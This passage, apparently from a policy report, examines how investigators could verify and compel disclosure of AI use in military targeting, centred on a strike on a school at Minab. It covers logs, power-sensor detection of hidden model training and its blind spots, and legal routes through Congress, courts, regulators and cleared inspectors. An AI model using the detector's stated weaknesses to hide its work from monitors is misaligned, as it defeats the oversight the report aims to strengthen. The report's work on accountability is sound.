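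The auditor also needs to know how long the server was busy, preferably without asking its owner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a GPU's power cable and trained a detector on the current that permitted work draws. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods in which someone was secretly training a model. It also caught, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

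Kimpson tested one GPU and a very small model. The detector also depends on reference recordings that are free of hidden work. When these included just 90 seconds of training, it missed one form of hidden training entirely. In a military case, the hidden work would more likely be translation than training, and a secret translation probably draws power in much the same way as a declared one. The sensor could still confirm that the server was busy for ten hours.

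### Undeclared machines and unrecorded decisions

All these methods work only on machines the auditor knows about. An analyst could translate the call with a downloaded model on a laptop, or ask an allied agency to do it, and the server's log would still be genuine and complete. Finding undeclared machines requires searches, informants or intelligence, and the record of arms control isn't encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever carried one out.

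The methods also can't show what people did with an output. If the unit included the target folder and the approval in the same tree, it could prove which version the commander approved at 13:30, but not that the commander read it or what a colleague said in the corridor about the workshop.

No military is publicly known to use any of these methods to prove to outsiders what its AI did in an operation. Some may well use hash chains or attestation to protect their own networks from intruders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building verification hardware into military systems such as drones, but calls the idea "still quite speculative".

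Armed forces have accepted intrusive checks on other weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable physical measurement that experts on every side would accept. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to track individual warheads while keeping their details secret, but no state has adopted it.

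Publishing a daily root would be a much smaller step, because it needs no new chips and discloses no prompts. The military could still refuse to produce the log after a bad strike, but it couldn't claim that the log never existed.

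## Who can compel disclosure

A published digest could prove that a log exists, but someone would still need the legal power to demand the log. In the Minab case, the people with the strongest powers to compel disclosure work for the Pentagon, and almost everyone else has had to rely on requests.

### The duty to investigate

Customary international law binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. It obliges a state to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by its own forces and, if appropriate, to prosecute the suspects (rule 158 in the Red Cross's study). Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike points out that US policy contains a similar duty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires an investigation of alleged violations, and an instruction from the Joint Chiefs requires that they be reported and investigated. A credible allegation is enough to trigger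 the duty, so the US didn't have to admit a violation first.

None of these rules mentions AI records. The argument that they still cover them is that a state with a duty to investigate can't lawfully destroy what the investigation needs. This is persuasive once someone has made a credible allegation, but much less so before then. If a unit deletes its prompts after 90 days and a family complains on day 120, nobody has destroyed evidence of a known incident. The duty to investigate is also a poor basis for requiring a unit to keep a log at all, so that requirement would probably have to come from domestic law.

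US federal records law fills part of the gap. Agencies may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and a prompt about a possible target is very probably a record. But one general schedule lets staff discard "intermediary" records, which they created only to produce another document, once they no longer need them. A unit could treat an AI summary as intermediary as soon as an analyst pastes a sentence from it into the target folder.

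### Commanders and inspectors general

A military investigator can question the soldiers involved and search classified systems, so the general who investigated Minab could probably get every government record in the case, including Maven's list for that day. Access to records that only a contractor holds may depend on the contract. But the general had no power to publish the report. In July, Senator Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth where the report was in the review process, who else had to sign off on it and what criteria the reviewers were using. He wanted answers by 14 August, but the Pentagon has not published any.

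The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent of the officers who ordered the strike. By law, the office has access to the department's records and can subpoena documents from companies, including Palantir and the developer of a model. In 2022, it published a redacted evaluation of how the department managed Project Maven's contracts. However, the Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry that touches on sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as he explains his reasons to Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

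Legal access doesn't help if the records are gone. In 2025 the office investigated Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen. Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the investigators had to rely on the copy a magazine had published. A classified AI log is unlikely to have a copy elsewhere. The office has not published a report on AI's role in the Minab strike.

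### Cuts to the civilian-harm offices

Someone usually has to assess a report of civilian harm before a full investigation can begin. The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm sets out how commands should prevent, assess and respond to it, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supports the commands. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), three House Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that budget cuts had left commands, including Central Command, without the resources to address civilian casualties. They also objected to his dismissal of top military lawyers in February 2025.

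Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the policy as intact on paper, though the resources for it have shrunk drastically since early 2025. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that the administration had sought to close the Center of Excellence, but that Congress would first have to repeal the requirement for one.

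The cuts can also cause investigators to lose evidence. Suppose a command receives 150 reports of civilian harm a year, and each takes one person 15 working days to assess. Ten people could assess nearly all of them, but one could assess only about 15. If the AI logs are deleted after 90 days, most of the logs relevant to the other 135 reports would be gone before anyone had read those reports.

### What members of Congress asked about Minab

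Jacobs, Ansari and Crow sent their letter on 12 March 2026, and The National (2026) reported that 120 House Democrats had signed it. They asked what role AI had in selecting targets and assessing intelligence in the Iran campaign, and at what point people reviewed its work. They also asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked the identification. They wanted a written response by 20 March.

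The Pentagon has not published an answer. Some members of Congress may have received one in a classified briefing, in which case they couldn't lawfully repeat it.

The wording would also have let the Pentagon answer truthfully while revealing little. An official could have said that AI did not identify the school, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building as military years earlier. That would have been true even if Maven had recommended the site and an officer had trusted the recommendation. The members would have done better to request specific records, such as Maven's list of recommended targets for 28 February and every prompt to a language model that mentioned the base.

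Other members asked about AI more briefly. A letter published by the Office of Senator Peters (2026) raised the reported use of AI to select and prioritise targets as an additional concern. Rep. Scholten's office says she requested a full briefing on the strike, including the role, "if any", of automated or AI-enabled targeting systems.

By July the senators were mostly asking for the missing report. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter in which 25 senators requested the complete, unredacted investigation by 20 July, along with a public version and a plan to prevent a repetition. They mentioned "technical safeguards" but did not ask about AI by name. If they receive the report, they will learn about AI only as far as the investigators pursued the question. A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was ongoing. Hegseth had said in March that it would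 take "as long as necessary", according to ProPublica.

None of these letters has legal force. Everyone who signed the March and July letters was a Democrat or a senator allied with the Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers. A committee can issue a subpoena, but this normally takes the support of its chair or a majority of its members. If an official defies the subpoena, the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute for contempt. A civil suit to enforce the subpoena can take years.

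Congress has more success when it withholds money. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's draft of the next defence act, would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until he gives a briefing on a laboratory project. Congress could also withhold money until it receives Maven's list. It wouldn't need a prosecutor or a judge to do this, though it would need enough votes to pass the restriction.

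### Duties to report AI use

Section 1061 of the 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons and the waiver's expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The directive largely leaves out software that only suggests targets, so the military could use Maven in thousands of strikes without having a waiver to report.

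The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would go further by creating a central programme for reporting AI incidents across the department. Incidents would be reported promptly to a designated official, who would have a way to obtain the relevant logs. They include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits, or operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

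This definition might not cover Minab. If Maven correctly displayed a site that the database had wrongly labelled, a commander could argue that the database caused the harm and that Maven had worked as designed. The unit would then have nothing to report, and the official would have no reason to ask for the logs, which might contain evidence that it had not. The official could argue more strongly from the clause on events that could have caused harm, but the unit would still decide first whether the event qualified. A safer rule would require a report whenever civilians die and an AI tool contributed to the target file, whether or not anyone thinks the tool was at fault.

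Congress would also learn little about individual cases. The annual reports, due from 2027 to 2031, would contain the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective actions. Another section of the House draft would require reports twice a year on which systems and uses the department has approved, restricted or suspended. Those reports could help an investigator show that a tool was available, but not that anyone used it in a particular strike.

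Senator Gillibrand's separate bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of certain high-consequence AI capabilities, but would let it delay notification when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills covered reviews or investigations of civilian harm that AI had contributed to, and that few required anyone to monitor such harm.

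A 2017 law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties in US operations. Congress could add a column to this report stating whether the target file included an AI product. An answer of "unknown" would also be informative.

### National courts

A judge can order the government to produce documents and can read classified ones in private. But a plaintiff must first have a valid case, and US law bars most damages claims arising from wartime combat. The parents of the children killed in Minab therefore have very little chance of getting Maven's records through an American court.

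The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, after a military aircraft carrying secret equipment crashed. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the court accepted its claim of secrecy without reading the report. A judge who does this can't check whether the document contains secrets or is only embarrassing. When the families obtained a declassified copy about half a century later, they found an account of poor maintenance and, in their view, no military secrets.

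Anyone can sue for records under freedom of information law, but the law exempts properly classified material. NPR sued over the strike on a van at Barisha and obtained a redacted review. Maven's part in the strike became public only later, through a book.

Officials sometimes disclose AI use when it helps their side. In June 2026, in a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer filed a sworn declaration about the government version of Grok. According to Just Security, he stated that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the Iran war. This is more specific than anything the Pentagon has published about AI at Minab, and an investigator can no longer assume that Claude was the only language model used in the campaign. But the declaration gives only a total, and "contributed" could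 describe almost any task. A lawyer in the case could have asked the officer which targets he meant, though the government would probably have objected that the answer was classified.

A court-martial might reveal the most. If the military charged an officer with dereliction of duty over Minab, the defence would want to show what Maven had displayed and whether the officer's superiors had told staff to rely on it. Military courts can let the prosecution replace classified evidence with a summary. If no summary is fair to the accused, the judge can dismiss the charge. The government may therefore have to choose between disclosing the evidence and losing the prosecution, which gives it a reason not to charge anyone.

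### European data-protection regulators

Regulators have unusually strong powers over the Israeli data on Microsoft's European servers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies that process personal data through an establishment in the EU, even if the customer and the people the data describes are elsewhere. A regulator can inspect a company's equipment and order it to hand over information and give access to the personal data itself. It could therefore go further than Microsoft's reviewers, who never opened the files.

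The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in December 2025, alleging that Microsoft had unlawfully processed Palestinians' data for the Israeli military. The commission said it was assessing the complaint. Most of the data was in the Netherlands, but the Irish commission would normally lead because Microsoft's main European establishment is in Ireland. The Dutch regulator could assist and object to a draft decision.

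The commission would face several obstacles. The regulation doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. That exception was presumably written for the member states' own security, but Microsoft or Israel could argue that it extends to a foreign army. Israel could also claim state immunity. The commission would avoid part of this problem by investigating only Microsoft, which has its own duties as the company that processes the data. The archive had also reportedly left the Netherlands by August 2025.

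The regulator could still ask for what remained: the contracts, the metering data, the engineers' messages and the record of data leaving the Dutch servers. These might show how much the unit stored and what Microsoft's staff knew about it. They wouldn't show whether an officer used a call to plan an airstrike, because that planning happened on the Israeli side.

### UN inquiries and international courts

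UN investigators can ask a government for documents but cannot punish a refusal. The Pentagon did not have to show the target folder for the school to the UN mission on Iran.

The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike, since neither Iran nor the United States is a member. It has jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because it has accepted Palestine as a member. The Netherlands and Ireland are members and must help the court obtain documents on their territory, with an exception for their own national security. The prosecutor could therefore ask Dutch authorities for Microsoft's records of the Israeli storage. There is no public sign of such a request. The US has imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutors and several of its judges, which makes American companies wary of dealing with it.

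In January 2024, in South Africa's genocide case, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ordered Israel to ensure the preservation of evidence related to the allegations. The order doesn't mention AI, but it could plausibly cover a log of how a unit chose targets in Gaza. The order is probably the clearest existing legal duty to keep such records. But the court has no inspectors to check compliance, and it can't force a state to produce a document. In its first case, over British warships that hit mines in the Corfu Channel in 1946, the court asked Britain for naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal.

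### What suppliers can do

A supplier has no public authority, but it can negotiate for an audit clause before it signs a contract. A useful clause would take effect when someone makes a credible allegation. It would require the customer to stop deleting records and let an agreed auditor with a security clearance read them. The supplier wouldn't have to see any prompts. However, few companies may want to be the first to ask for such a clause after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over contract terms.

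The Senate committee's draft would order a study of commercial cloud software on classified networks, including "mechanisms for vendor access to customer data". The committee seems to want to make such software easier to buy. The same mechanisms could give a supplier records to audit, but the study isn't due until January 2028.

Suspending a service, as Microsoft did, punishes the customer but doesn't produce any records. It may also reduce what outsiders can learn, since the customer will take its future work to another company. A supplier that wants information should ask for it before suspending the service, while the customer still risks losing access by refusing.

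Employees may know more than their company's managers. The House draft would set up a protected way for soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier to report AI incidents in good faith. A Palantir engineer who noticed that Maven had imported labels without their warnings could use it. The draft would protect people from retaliation by the Pentagon "on the basis of that report alone", so an official could still punish the engineer by citing a second reason. It's unclear whether the wording would stop Palantir from dismissing the engineer. The report would go to the Pentagon, which could classify it. Existing law already protects many contractor employees who go to Congress or an inspector general.

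### The case for secrecy, and inspectors with clearances

Militaries have good reasons to keep these records secret. A target folder can reveal which phones an agency intercepts or which official is an informant. If militants learned that changing phones often raised their score, they would stop doing it. Officers may also speak less openly in an internal review if they expect newspapers to publish what they say.

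Commanders also want to keep control over operations, so that no outsider can delay a strike while troops are under fire. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a system designed for counter-insurgency was unlikely to suit a war with a power such as China. William Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told the same magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

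Most of these objections concern publication, or interference during an operation. They apply much less to an inspector with a security clearance who reads the records afterwards in a military building and has no say over future strikes. The inspector would publish only short findings. The table gives invented examples for a case like Minab.

| Question | Records the inspector reads | Finding the inspector publishes |
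|---|---|---|
| Was the tool available? | User accounts, software versions | The targeting staff had Maven and one language model |
| Did anyone use it? | Usage logs | Staff used Maven. The logs show no use of the language model |
| For which task? | Searches and prompts | Maven listed the site after a search for naval bases |
| Did its output enter the target file? | The folder's history | An officer added the site four minutes after the search |
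| Did it change the decision? | Approval papers, interviews | Not established |

These findings would give the public far more information about AI's role than the Pentagon has so far, without revealing a source, a threshold or an officer's name.

Official investigators have done harder work than verifying what an AI tool did in a military operation. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee read more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's secret detention programme, and the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages in 2014. The inspector general of Australia's armed forces, who could compel witnesses to answer, spent four years investigating allegations against special forces in Afghanistan. The public version of his report, released in 2020, disclosed credible evidence of 39 unlawful killings but withheld names and operational details.

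The arrangement can also go wrong, as it did in the Senate inquiry, when CIA employees improperly searched computers that the agency had provided for the committee's staff. An agency that grants clearances can delay or withdraw them, and an inspector who depends on its staff to find records may see only what they choose to produce. The law should therefore let the inspector search the systems directly and publish the number of requests that the military refused. It should also give someone other than the Secretary of Defense the final decision on what stays secret.

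Readers would still have to trust the inspector, since they couldn't check the findings against the records. An Iranian parent has little reason to trust an American official with a Pentagon clearance. A panel that included an inspector from an allied country might help somewhat, but the US probably wouldn't show its target folders to an inspector whom Iran trusted.
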